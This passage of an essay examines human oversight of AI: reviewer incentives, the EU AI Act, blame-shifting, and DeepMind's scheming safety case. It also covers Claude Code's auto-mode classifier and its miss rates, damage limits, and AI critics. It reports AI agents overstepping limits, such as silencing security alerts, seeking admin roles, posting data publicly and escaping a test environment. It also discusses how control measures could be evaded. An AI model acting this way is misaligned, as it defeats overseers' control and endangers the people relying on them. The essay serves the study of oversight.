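If the failure rate p is tiny, the chance that the output is correct is close to 1 whatever the reviewer does. In the simplest case, the reviewer either checks properly, at a cost of $10, or does not check at all. A reviewer who is paid R per correct output earns R − 10 by checking and an average of (1 − p)R by approving everything. Checking is worthwhile only if R is at least 10/p, but the employer then owes R on almost every case. At a failure rate of 1%, the employer would pay about $1,000 per case for $10 of work, and a reviewer who approved everything unread would still collect an average of $990 per case.

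Yin and colleagues prove that under any payment rule based only on whether the final outputs are correct, the necessary payment rises without limit as the failure rate, p, falls toward zero. Spot checks do not prevent this, because nearly all the checked outputs will be correct too, and neither do bonuses for high average accuracy. For the simplest rules, the payment grows at least in proportion to 1/p, so it rises at least a hundredfold when the failure rate falls from 1% to 0.01%. For more elaborate rules, the proof guarantees only that the payment grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of 1/p, which doubles over the same range. A more elaborate rule might therefore cost much less than a simple one.

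In the model, reviewers care only about money and effort. The German radiologists caught about 69% of the cancers that the software missed, although fewer than 1% of the women they screened had cancer, and they presumably cared about their patients. Such concern works like a private reward. If catching a failure is worth $1,000 to a reviewer without a bonus, the employer doesn't need to offer one at a failure rate of 1%. At 0.01%, however, the employer would have to add $99,000. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary for managers, concludes that professional norms alone will not sustain attention when AI rarely fails. That follows from the model, but the summary doesn't measure how much such norms help.

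### Ways round the problem

Paying only for catches keeps the average cost down, but few people would work hard for a reward that comes roughly once a year. The employer also has to verify each catch. A reviewer with $100,000 at stake has a strong motive to dispute harmless outputs, or to cause a failure and then find it.

Punishing reviewers for misses can also give them too little reason to check when failures are rare. Suppose that losing the job would cost a reviewer $50,000 and that the employer always traces a miss to the person responsible. At a failure rate of 0.01%, skipping a check carries an expected loss of $5, less than the $10 of effort it saves.

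Yin and colleagues propose that the employer deliberately make the AI wrong in a small share of cases and pay the reviewer a bonus for each planted error they correct. If 2% of cases contain a planted error, a $500 bonus is enough to motivate a check that costs $10, however reliable the AI is otherwise. The employer still pays an average of $10 per case, but a reviewer who handles 50 cases a day now earns a bonus about once a day.

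This is a good solution for routine errors if reviewers cannot recognise the planted ones without doing the check. Yin and colleagues suggest planting mistakes the AI has made before, because these look natural. Their experiments assume a formula for how workers respond to pay, so they do not show how real reviewers would behave. The scheme was also designed for tasks such as labelling data. With an AI agent that can delete files, the employer would have to make sure that a planted command could not run even if the reviewer approved it.

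The larger problem is that the employer must know the right answer to every planted case, so the bonus only rewards catching failures that someone has already imagined. A thorough reviewer may still find something new, but one who learns what the planted errors look like can earn every bonus without looking for anything else.

An employer could try to pay for effort directly, by logging how long reviewers spend on each case or whether they open the relevant files. But the students who inspected circuit boards after a robot had checked them still missed more defects, even though they uncovered almost all of each board. Written evidence for each decision would be harder to fake, but requiring it makes every check more expensive.

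Wharton's summary recommends AI systems that are predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, so that people know where to look. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) provides some support for dividing the work this way. It found that people reduced their effort when the AI's prediction was confident, and that the best policy was to automate the confident cases and give people the uncertain ones. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors in 10,000 cases, and 80 of them fall in a recognisable group of 400. The failure rate in that group is 20%, and a reward of $50 per catch is enough to motivate someone to check it. But the other 9,600 cases still contain 20 errors, likely including failures that nobody anticipated, and motivating someone to look for those 20 would take a reward of $4,800 per catch.

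A firm may reasonably decide that such a search is not worth it. Wharton's summary lists alternatives such as delaying the adoption of better AI, accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged. The firm has less reason to check for failures when other people bear the harm. Suppose a failure has a 0.01% probability and would do $1 million of damage. A $10 check that prevents it avoids $100 of expected harm, so the check is well worth making. But if the firm would pay for only 2% of the damage, the check saves it only $2, and it will not pay for the check unless someone requires it to.

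### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act would make firms provide oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education, policing and critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Article 14* lists what the people assigned to oversee such a system must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- Understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance.
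- Doubt it, by remaining aware of automation bias.
- Override it, by deciding not to use it in a particular situation or by disregarding or reversing its output.
- Stop it, with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

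The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it, identify the necessary safeguards, and either build them in or specify them for the deployer. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

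Neither article places a duty on the overseer personally. This seems right, since the overseer controls neither the design of the system nor the workload. But the articles also don't specify how much time a person should have for each case, what share of failures they should catch, or how an employer should treat someone who halts a profitable system by mistake. They cover information, skill and authority much better than motive. An employee with formal authority to press the stop button may still hesitate if every false alarm counts against them.

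The duty to make reviewers aware of automation bias is perhaps the weakest. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act divides responsibility for this bias unevenly between providers and deployers, that its focus on providers neglects design and context as causes, and that the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce. A regulator can check that a training course mentions automation bias, but cannot easily check whether reviewers remember it while working. Even reviewers who remember it may not benefit much, since Mackworth's observers did no better when he urged them to be especially attentive.

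Most of these duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the AI Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force six days earlier, postponed them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the delay covers the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, which include Articles 14 and 26. The amending law, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, does not change the wording of either article.

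The Omnibus weakened a related duty. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now only have to take measures that support such understanding. The law also clarifies that software that only assists users or improves performance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety, so fewer systems may fall under Article 14. According to White & Case, the delay is meant to give businesses time while technical standards are still being prepared. Those standards could define what effective oversight means in practice, which the Act leaves open.

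### Whether oversight rules legitimise flawed systems

Ben Green analysed 41 policy documents that call for human discretion, and argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that such policies can do harm. He says the evidence suggests that people cannot do most of what the policies require. He also argues that the policies make flawed algorithms easier to adopt, because an official can answer any objection by pointing to the person who will check the results. This gives the agency and the vendor a false sense of security and someone else to hold responsible.

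A 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court case illustrates the second step. A judge had sentenced a defendant after consulting COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The defendant objected that he could not examine how the program calculated his score, because the company treated its method as a trade secret. The court allowed judges to keep using such scores, with written warnings about their limits, partly because it expected judges to exercise their own discretion. Green doubts that judges can correct a score when they cannot see how it was calculated.

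In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) makes a similar criticism of recent American rules for AI in government and warns policymakers against confusing human presence with human judgment. In Spatola's own experiments, people came to rely more on systems that gave them direct answers than on systems that supported deliberation. When a direct-answer system later gave wrong guidance, this reliance made people worse at noticing even obvious errors. An agency that judged the system by the time it saved in the first months would have considered it a success.

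Green's second step depends on what officials would do without an oversight rule. If they would otherwise reject a flawed system, the rule does harm by reassuring them into adopting it. If they would adopt the system anyway, without any review, even a weak reviewer helps. Both probably happen, and nobody seems to have measured how often. Green proposes shifting the burden of proof to agencies. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use and show evidence that the planned oversight works, and the public or its representatives would then review the case. Under that proposal, an agency could not rely on approval prompts without explaining why its staff would do better than the testers who blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands.

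Defenders of oversight rules can reply that human overseers do more than catch errors in advance. A named person with authority over a decision can be asked to explain it, and anyone harmed by the decision can take a complaint to that person. The EU's data protection law already gives people a right to human intervention in certain fully automated decisions, and a right to contest them. Article 26 of the EU's AI Act would add a duty to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. Without this notice, few would know they had anything to contest.

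Appeals also make the reviewer's job much easier. Suppose an agency's system decides 10,000 benefit claims and gets 100 wrong. If 75 of the people it wronged appeal, along with 225 whose claims it decided correctly, a quarter of the appeals will be justified, whereas only one in a hundred of all the decisions is wrong. At that rate, the reward needed to motivate a $10 check in the earlier calculation falls from $1,000 to $40. Each appellant also has a strong incentive to point out what the system overlooked.

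This is a good reason to keep people in charge of decisions about benefits, jobs and parole, even if they are poor monitors. But it does not make oversight an effective defence against catastrophes, because an appeal needs a victim who knows about the harm and a decision that somebody can still reverse. For example, nobody would have appealed when OpenAI's agent silenced alerts to the security team.

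### Moral crumple zones

A named overseer may also serve as somebody to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system may similarly absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

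The aftermath of the Tempe crash looks much like this. In March 2019 a county prosecutor announced she had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020 a grand jury charged the employee behind the wheel with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to endangerment, a lesser charge, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Nobody who had designed the software or decided how to staff the cars faced a criminal charge.

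The case is a mixed example, because the investigators concluded that an attentive driver could have stopped in time. The employee was at fault for looking away, but she received all of the criminal punishment when she was only partly responsible. The same investigators called her distraction a typical effect of complacency about automation, and she could not restore the second employee or the emergency braking that Uber had removed. Long hours of uneventful watching can also wear down the self-control that Sterz and colleagues consider necessary for responsibility.

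Who gets blamed for a crash affects safety as well as fairness. Prosecuting an operator may make other operators more careful for a while, but a company can do far more than an operator to reduce the risk. If only the operator is blamed, the company has less reason to pay for a second person or a better alert. Uber did face some consequences. It reached a settlement with relatives of the woman who died, and Arizona suspended its tests. These consequences may well have done more than the prosecution to change how Uber ran its cars, since the operator was charged two years after the crash.

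Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, see a similar shift of responsibility in how companies sell AI agents. They argue that developers, deployers and users should share oversight, but that nearly all of the burden now falls on users. Guidelines and on-screen messages tell users to "audit" outputs and "double-check" for mistakes, but the tools to do this are virtually absent. This position paper does not measure how often users take the blame, but approval prompts can shift blame to them. A user who clicks "approve" for 50 commands, and then for one that deletes a database, will be on record as having authorised the deletion.

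Holding a named overseer responsible for a decision is fair only if they have the information and authority to change it. Otherwise, they take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, authority and support, which also helps protect overseers from unfair blame.

### When a developer's safety argument relies on oversight

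AI developers also rely on human oversight when they argue that their models are safe to use. They can do this in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025 Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. To do so, the model would need the stealth of the most skilled humans and an understanding of its own situation, and DeepMind's tests suggested that it did not have both.

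The first half of that argument relies on human oversight. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so an AI system under comparable oversight would need top human-level stealth to succeed. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) judged this reliance on oversight unjustified. It found no formal threat modelling, case studies or measurements behind the reasoning, which it described as an intuitive analogy.

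The reviewers also looked for cases in which people under ordinary oversight had caused severe harm without any stealth, and they found two clear ones. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, faulty code installed by the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. These cases show that one bad change can cause severe harm if it reaches a sufficiently powerful system and the usual checks miss it. Because both were accidents at other companies, they do not show that a saboteur would get past Google's controls.

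The comparison with employees has other weaknesses. AI systems can act faster and on a larger scale than employees, and can produce more work than people could realistically review. Copies of one model may also make the same mistake at the same time, which a thousand employees rarely do. The people watching the AI systems are subject to automation bias, alert fatigue and time pressure, and the model's outputs may manipulate them. Above all, the reviewers could not tell what the oversight consisted of, because the safety case covered "internal deployment" at Google, which has about 185,000 employees, without specifying which teams would use the model, what for, or who would watch it.

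The review has limits. Its six members each spent about a day a week on it for three months, had little contact with DeepMind, and set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. They could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to make a decision or had published it only as research, which would call for a lower standard. Their criticism of oversight also builds on doubts that DeepMind raised in the paper. They praised the company for publishing the argument and thought the gaps in it were typical of the field.

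The reviewers' whole task was to look for faults, and they had nothing to lose by finding one. A developer's own staff have conflicting incentives, because a serious flaw in their safety case could delay a product. Barrett and colleagues give such conflicts, along with confirmation bias, as the reason for external review. They recommend that developers tell outside reviewers what would invalidate the safety case and describe the system and its surroundings, including who oversees it and how.

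## Arrangements that could make oversight work

Outside reviewers can judge a developer's oversight only if they know what good oversight would look like. Many arrangements, such as planted errors, help with failures that somebody has already listed. The useful test is whether an arrangement would also help with a catastrophe that nobody anticipated.

### From single actions to goals and plans

People who use AI agents already reject plans much more often than single actions. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of the prompts that ask permission for one action but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

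Anthropic's 1,053 testers approved most of the clearly dangerous commands they saw, which is stronger evidence of carelessness than users' 97% approval rate. That rate alone does not prove that users are careless, because most commands are safe. If only one in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them.

The 39% also does not prove that users are vigilant about plans. Someone who asks for a faster website may reject a plan because they want to keep the current layout or prefer a different programming tool. If users reject 39% of plans purely as a matter of taste, they will reject 39% of the dangerous plans too, without noticing any danger. When the agent then revises the plan to keep the layout, the dangerous step may well remain. A fair test would plant a dangerous step in a plan and record whether people objected to that step.

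Still, reviewing plans has an advantage over reviewing individual actions when nobody anticipated the failure. If a hospital manager's agent plans to shorten a waiting list by removing patients who ignore a text message, the manager can see that this defeats the purpose. The same manager would probably notice nothing odd about a single edit to the patient database.

A plan leaves out whatever the agent decides along the way. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to post it on a public code-sharing site instead. Someone who had approved a plan to upload the report would not have agreed to post it publicly.

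Something therefore has to check the AI's actions as well, and Anthropic now largely uses software to do this. From 14 August 2026, automated checks replaced routine approvals by default in new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In October the company announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. A quarter of interactive sessions were already starting in a mode that skips permission checks, so for the users who ran them, the automated checks add oversight that was missing.

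Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that allows actions that change nothing, such as reading a file. It also allows edits inside the project's folder, because the user can review them later. Most other actions go to a classifier, an AI model that receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed action but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use explanations to get an action approved. The classifier's quick first stage blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second stage rechecks the blocked actions and allows those that seem harmless.

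The second stage makes the classifier block fewer harmless actions but miss more of the actions it should stop. In a test on 10,000 real actions, it reduced the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, the share missed rose from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate with the second stage could plausibly be from about 10% to 30%.

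In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who tells the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not clearly permitted it to overwrite the project's history. Approving goals instead of actions makes this worse, because the more general the approval, the more the software has to infer what it covers.

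The classifier has more than 20 rules about what to block, which amount to a list of known dangers. It also has a general principle that anything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. This principle could stop an action that nobody had thought to forbid, because applying it requires only a comparison with what the user asked for. The 52 cases cannot show how well the principle works, because they include only failures that a person noticed, when an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards.

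A test by Apollo Research is more encouraging. Apollo shared one set of attacks with Anthropic and withheld another. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier against the shared set, the classifier caught about half of the withheld attacks it had previously missed. It had evidently learned more than the particular examples, although Apollo had devised both sets.

### Limits that need no prediction of the cause

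A company can also limit the damage a failure could do, without trying to recognise the failure itself. Suppose it caps an agent's refunds at a total of $500 a day, and an accountant reviews them weekly. Whether the agent misreads an instruction, obeys a fraudulent email or fails in a way nobody has imagined, the company can lose at most $3,500 in refunds before the review. It can calculate this limit without knowing how likely a failure is, which testing often cannot establish for rare events.

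Security engineers call one version of this idea "least privilege", which means giving each person or program only the access its task requires. An agent at Anthropic was asked to set up read-only access to billing records and tried to assign a role with full administrative control, but a classifier stopped it. If the agent had lacked permission to assign that role, the attempt would have failed even if the classifier had missed it.

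Stock-market circuit breakers, which automatically halt trading when prices move too far, apply the same reasoning to speed. The "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading seems to have played a part, led to new ones. Suppose an exchange halts trading in a share for ten minutes whenever its price falls by 10% within five minutes. The halt would happen whether a faulty program, a mistyped order or a false rumour caused the fall, because the rule depends only on the price. People then have ten minutes to find out what is happening, which makes the time condition easier to meet.

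A trading firm can apply such a rule to itself. Knight Capital's faulty code cost it an average of about $10 million a minute. At that rate, a rule that cut off its orders after a loss of $20 million would have stopped them in about two minutes, even if nobody had foreseen the fault, provided that the firm could measure its losses as they arose. Claude Code has a modest version of this safeguard. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, it stops acting on its own and goes back to asking the user for approval.

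Such limits also hinder legitimate activity. A circuit breaker stops trading even when a price fall is justified, such as after a company admits to fraud, so shareholders who want to sell have to wait. Traders who expect a halt may also rush to sell before it, speeding up the fall. The $500 limit on refunds would be a serious nuisance when a product recall leaves thousands of customers owed money at once. Restricting an agent's access takes work too. Anthropic describes running an agent in an isolated environment as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network breaks the isolation.

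A more basic weakness is that somebody still has to predict where the harm will show up. The agent with the refund limit could leak customers' addresses without spending a dollar. Slow failures can also stay below a threshold. A share that fell by 9% every five minutes would never trigger the exchange's rule, yet it would lose 43% of its value in half an hour. Even so, a company can probably list the main ways its agents could do harm much more completely than it can list the reasons they might. These ways include spending money, deleting data, sending information outside and granting access.

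Making actions reversible helps even when nobody has predicted the type of harm, as long as someone notices it in time. Version control stores earlier versions of files, so programmers can usually undo an agent's edits. But an agent with enough access can destroy the stored versions. Keeping a copy that the agent cannot reach is safer than relying on a rule against deletion.

Stored copies cannot undo the leak of a secret, so Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets outside. A user who wants to send them must switch modes or run the command personally. For some other actions, a delay can make them reversible for a while. If a bank holds large transfers for 24 hours, the customer has a day to cancel a bad one, but the hold also delays every legitimate transfer by a day.

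### The dispute over how long such limits will work

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are the best-known defenders of this kind of control. *AI as Normal Technology*, their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, criticizes discussions of control for concentrating on two extremes: leaving safety decisions to the AI system itself, and having a person approve every action. They expect approving every action to fail because it removes much of the benefit of automation, so either the person approves actions without checking them or a less safe competitor wins. Something like both seems to have happened with Claude Code, whose users approved nearly every approval prompt and often switched the prompts off.

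Narayanan and Kapoor see many options between these extremes. They list least privilege, circuit breakers and reversible actions, along with audits, live monitoring and fail-safes, which put a malfunctioning system into a safe state. They also include formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that software meets its specification. Formal verification does little about a danger that nobody thought of, because the specification won't cover it. A fail-safe handles such dangers better if engineers can define a safe state, as they can for a lift.

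Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to adopt such controls mostly out of self-interest, because badly controlled AI would make too many errors to be worth using, and they want regulation where self-interest is not enough. Their main example is driverless cars, where Waymo has done better than Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit, which they regard as less careful. But a car crash is public and easy to blame on a company. They themselves contrast it with the harms of social media, which are hard to trace and which market pressure has not prevented. Rare catastrophes are hard for market pressure to prevent even if they are easy to trace, because a firm that skips a costly precaution may outperform its careful rivals for years before anything goes wrong.

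Their optimism also depends on AI systems not becoming much more capable than people who use AI. As one test, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. The best AI systems have since roughly matched professional forecasters, which makes the prediction less secure but does not refute it. The essay also excludes military AI, so it does not address Wiener's example of machines that decide when to launch nuclear weapons.

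In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan recommend resilience, the capacity to withstand and adapt to harm, over restrictions on which AI models companies can release. Most of their examples concern deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks on schools and power grids, but the idea applies more widely. A hospital that can work from paper records for a day is better protected against hackers, a misbehaving AI agent and a faulty software update, even if it cannot predict which will come first. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that governments have invested too little in resilience, partly because it requires so many agencies to cooperate. Resilience also cannot help with a harm from which nobody recovers.

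Narayanan (2026) defends his framework in *What will be left for us to work on?* but accepts that it might stop applying if there is some discontinuity, such as AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves.

Critics think such a discontinuity is likely and may come soon. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), from AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the AI 2027 scenario, agrees that control is valuable while AI systems are about as capable as people, mainly because it gives people time to find something better. But it doubts that control would hold against far more capable systems, just as a good password protects people from ordinary criminals but not from a determined national spy agency. Spy agencies themselves don't rely on passwords alone, and also try hard to make sure their employees are not working for the enemy. The essay concludes that developers likewise need AI systems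 that do not want to defeat the controls.

As this objection shows, people sometimes do need to predict the cause. The refund limit works against any failure in which the agent does not try to get around it. An agent that did try might change the setting, open a second account or persuade an employee to raise the limit, and somebody would have to anticipate and block each route. A more capable agent could find more routes. An OpenAI model has already got past a barrier its developers relied on, when it broke out of its test environment to hack Hugging Face. A limit that a separate organisation enforces, such as a bank that refuses payments above a certain amount, is probably harder to defeat than one in the agent's own settings, but persuasion or theft could still defeat it.

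The AI Futures Project also thinks that the least cautious users will determine how fast AI spreads. It points to a 2025 update after which the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Grok was soon back online, and millions of people kept consulting it. The project also cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and says they mostly bypassed their institutions to do so. A hospital's limits on its own software don't affect a chatbot on a doctor's phone. However, a chatbot that gives advice can do less direct damage than an agent that controls equipment, and doctors' casual use of chatbots does not show that hospitals would be equally casual about such agents.

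### Using AI to help people judge AI

Limits can contain a failure, but people still have to judge an agent's work, which may be too long or too technical for them to follow. AI could help by criticizing the work, because checking a criticism is often easier than finding the fault. An overseer who would need half an hour to read the messages between several agents might need only a minute to check an AI critic's claim that one message contains an error. A critic asked what could go wrong might also raise a danger that nobody had listed.

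The critic may be mistaken or misleading. To address this, researchers have proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Suppose one says that a change to a security program is harmless, and the other says that it silences alerts and points to the line responsible. The first system has to explain that line, and the judge needs to understand only that line, not the whole program. Researchers hope that a false claim has a weak point and that an opponent trying to win will find it.

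This hope can fail because the weak point may be spread across thousands of lines, or because the judge may find the wrong side more persuasive. For unanticipated events, the worst case is that neither system notices the danger, because then the judge never hears about it.

AI critics can change what reviewers report. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) studied people reviewing AI-generated video advertisements, with AI "judges" that flagged possible faults. On the same 60 advertisements, reviewers who could not see the judges' findings said that the product looked wrong in an average of 26% of scenes. When reviewers could see the findings, a majority said the product looked wrong in 58% of scenes. Because the first figure is an average and the second is a majority verdict, the true effect may be larger or smaller. The extra reports could include both real faults that reviewers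 would otherwise have missed and false alarms that they accepted from the AI.

The findings took time to read. The median review lasted 4.1 minutes with them and 2.9 minutes without, so a reviewer who could handle 100 advertisements without the findings would handle about 71 in the same time with them. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, also warns that extra oversight aids involve trade-offs between understanding and workload.

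Critics are less useful when they have no clear fault to point to. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models could judge proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored proposals written by an AI model, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The final test used 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five and about which the researchers felt strongly confident. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the proposal that the researchers preferred 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers and 50% for guessing. Each model's result had a margin of error of roughly ten points, so even the best one was hard to distinguish from chance.

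The test measures agreement with experts, not whether the research would have succeeded. If the experts shared a blind spot, a model without it would score lower. People also found the task hard, with an estimated agreement of only 53% before they discussed the proposals. Agreement rose to 68% for judgments made with strong confidence after discussion, and rose further when Baig and colleagues kept only pairs with a clear gap in scores. Some disagreements arose because one person had misread a proposal, a kind of mistake that debate should expose. But agreement can rise without accuracy rising, and these discussions were between people rather than AI systems.

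With results like these, an overseer should give little weight to a model's overall verdict on an unfamiliar safety plan. A specific criticism is more useful, because the overseer can check it without trusting the model's judgment.

Using several AI critics helps less than it seems to if they share blind spots. Suppose each critic misses 10% of failures, and 8% of all failures are ones none of them can recognise. Two critics with independent errors would both miss only 1% of failures, but even 20 of these critics would all miss at least 8%. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), which tested several configurations of one AI model with public services in mind, cautions that agreement among them is not independent evidence because they came from the same model family. Models from different companies tend to share errors too, as Sonnet and Gemini did in the study by Shi and colleagues.

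AI assistance can also make human reviewers less independent of each other. Without the AI judges' findings, one reviewer of the advertisements marked far fewer scenes than another. With the findings, that reviewer marked 59% of scenes, close to the 64% that colleagues marked in the same advertisements. The AI may have helped an inattentive reviewer catch up. But a manager who sees three reviewers agree should know whether they all started from the same AI's suggestions.

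### Supporting the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues think that developers and employers should support overseers' attention and skills as seriously as they improve the agents. They collect measures from earlier research on automation and add some of their own. Their paper does not test the collection, and it calls for others to evaluate it. The evidence for individual measures varies widely:

| Measure | Evidence so far | Help with an unlisted failure |
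|---|---|---|
| Recording your own judgment before seeing the AI's | German radiologists who read mammograms first caught most of the cancers the software missed, but the study did not compare them with radiologists who saw its results first | Good, if you have the information to recognise the failure |
| Breaks | Mackworth found that a half-hour break could restore detection | Some, because an alert person is more likely to notice anything odd |
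| Planted errors | Raised detection in visual searches, but not for a different kind of target | Little, except to show whether someone is paying attention |
| Regular work without AI | Bainbridge recommended it, and studies of doctors disagree about how much skill AI use erodes | Probably some, since diagnosing a new problem takes skill |
| Tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise | New proposal, untested | Indirect, by showing that scrutiny has weakened |
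| Tracking whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as reviewers tire | New proposal, untested | Indirect, as above |

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers has drawbacks. An employer could use the data to judge people's performance, and reviewers who know what the employer measures can change their behavior to suit it. For example, if the employer records whether reviewers ask for more information, they can ask without reading the answer.

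The proposal to track an agent's writing comes from a worry about training. Developers commonly train models on people's reactions and judge agents partly by whether users accept their work. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training could reward agents for confident summaries and simplified plans, which overseers would then approve even faster. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as a possible feedback loop but have not shown that it has happened. It would weaken the review of both plans and actions.

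Independent information is probably the most valuable support for catching what nobody anticipated. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking an agent's summaries against the raw logs of what it did. Anthropic's classifier provides some indirect evidence, because it became worse at catching agents that overstepped when it could read the agent's own messages and the output of its tools. Anthropic thinks the longer record was harder to read and gave the agent's own account more influence. People may respond differently, but an overseer who reads only the agent's summary depends completely on that account. American officers could cancel the false alarm of 1979 without knowing about the training tape because they had raw sensor data.

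Smaller workloads would give people time to use such information, but someone would then have to choose what they review. *Beyond accuracy* points out that oversight depends on which outputs reach reviewers as well as on the reviewers' competence. Suppose a company's agents take 5,000 actions a day, and two reviewers each spend seven hours a day checking them, at ten minutes per action. Together they can check 84 actions, or about 1.7%. If an automated system picks all 84, the reviewers will see only actions it flags as suspicious.

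Choosing some of the actions at random avoids this, because a random sample does not depend on anyone's idea of what a failure looks like. If one action in 1,000 contains a new kind of failure, and the reviewers always recognise it, checking 84 random actions a day would find it after about 12 days on average. By then it would have happened about 60 times. Random checks are a reasonable way to find recurring failures that the company can repair, but they offer almost no protection against a failure that is catastrophic the first time.

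Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that the person overseeing an agent should not benefit when its work is approved. Few users of coding agents meet that condition, because they want the task finished and each objection delays it. An employer could ask someone from another project to review the plan and a sample of the logs, and count the review as part of that person's job. For someone who uses an agent alone, strict limits on what the agent can access are likely to help more than another request for approval.
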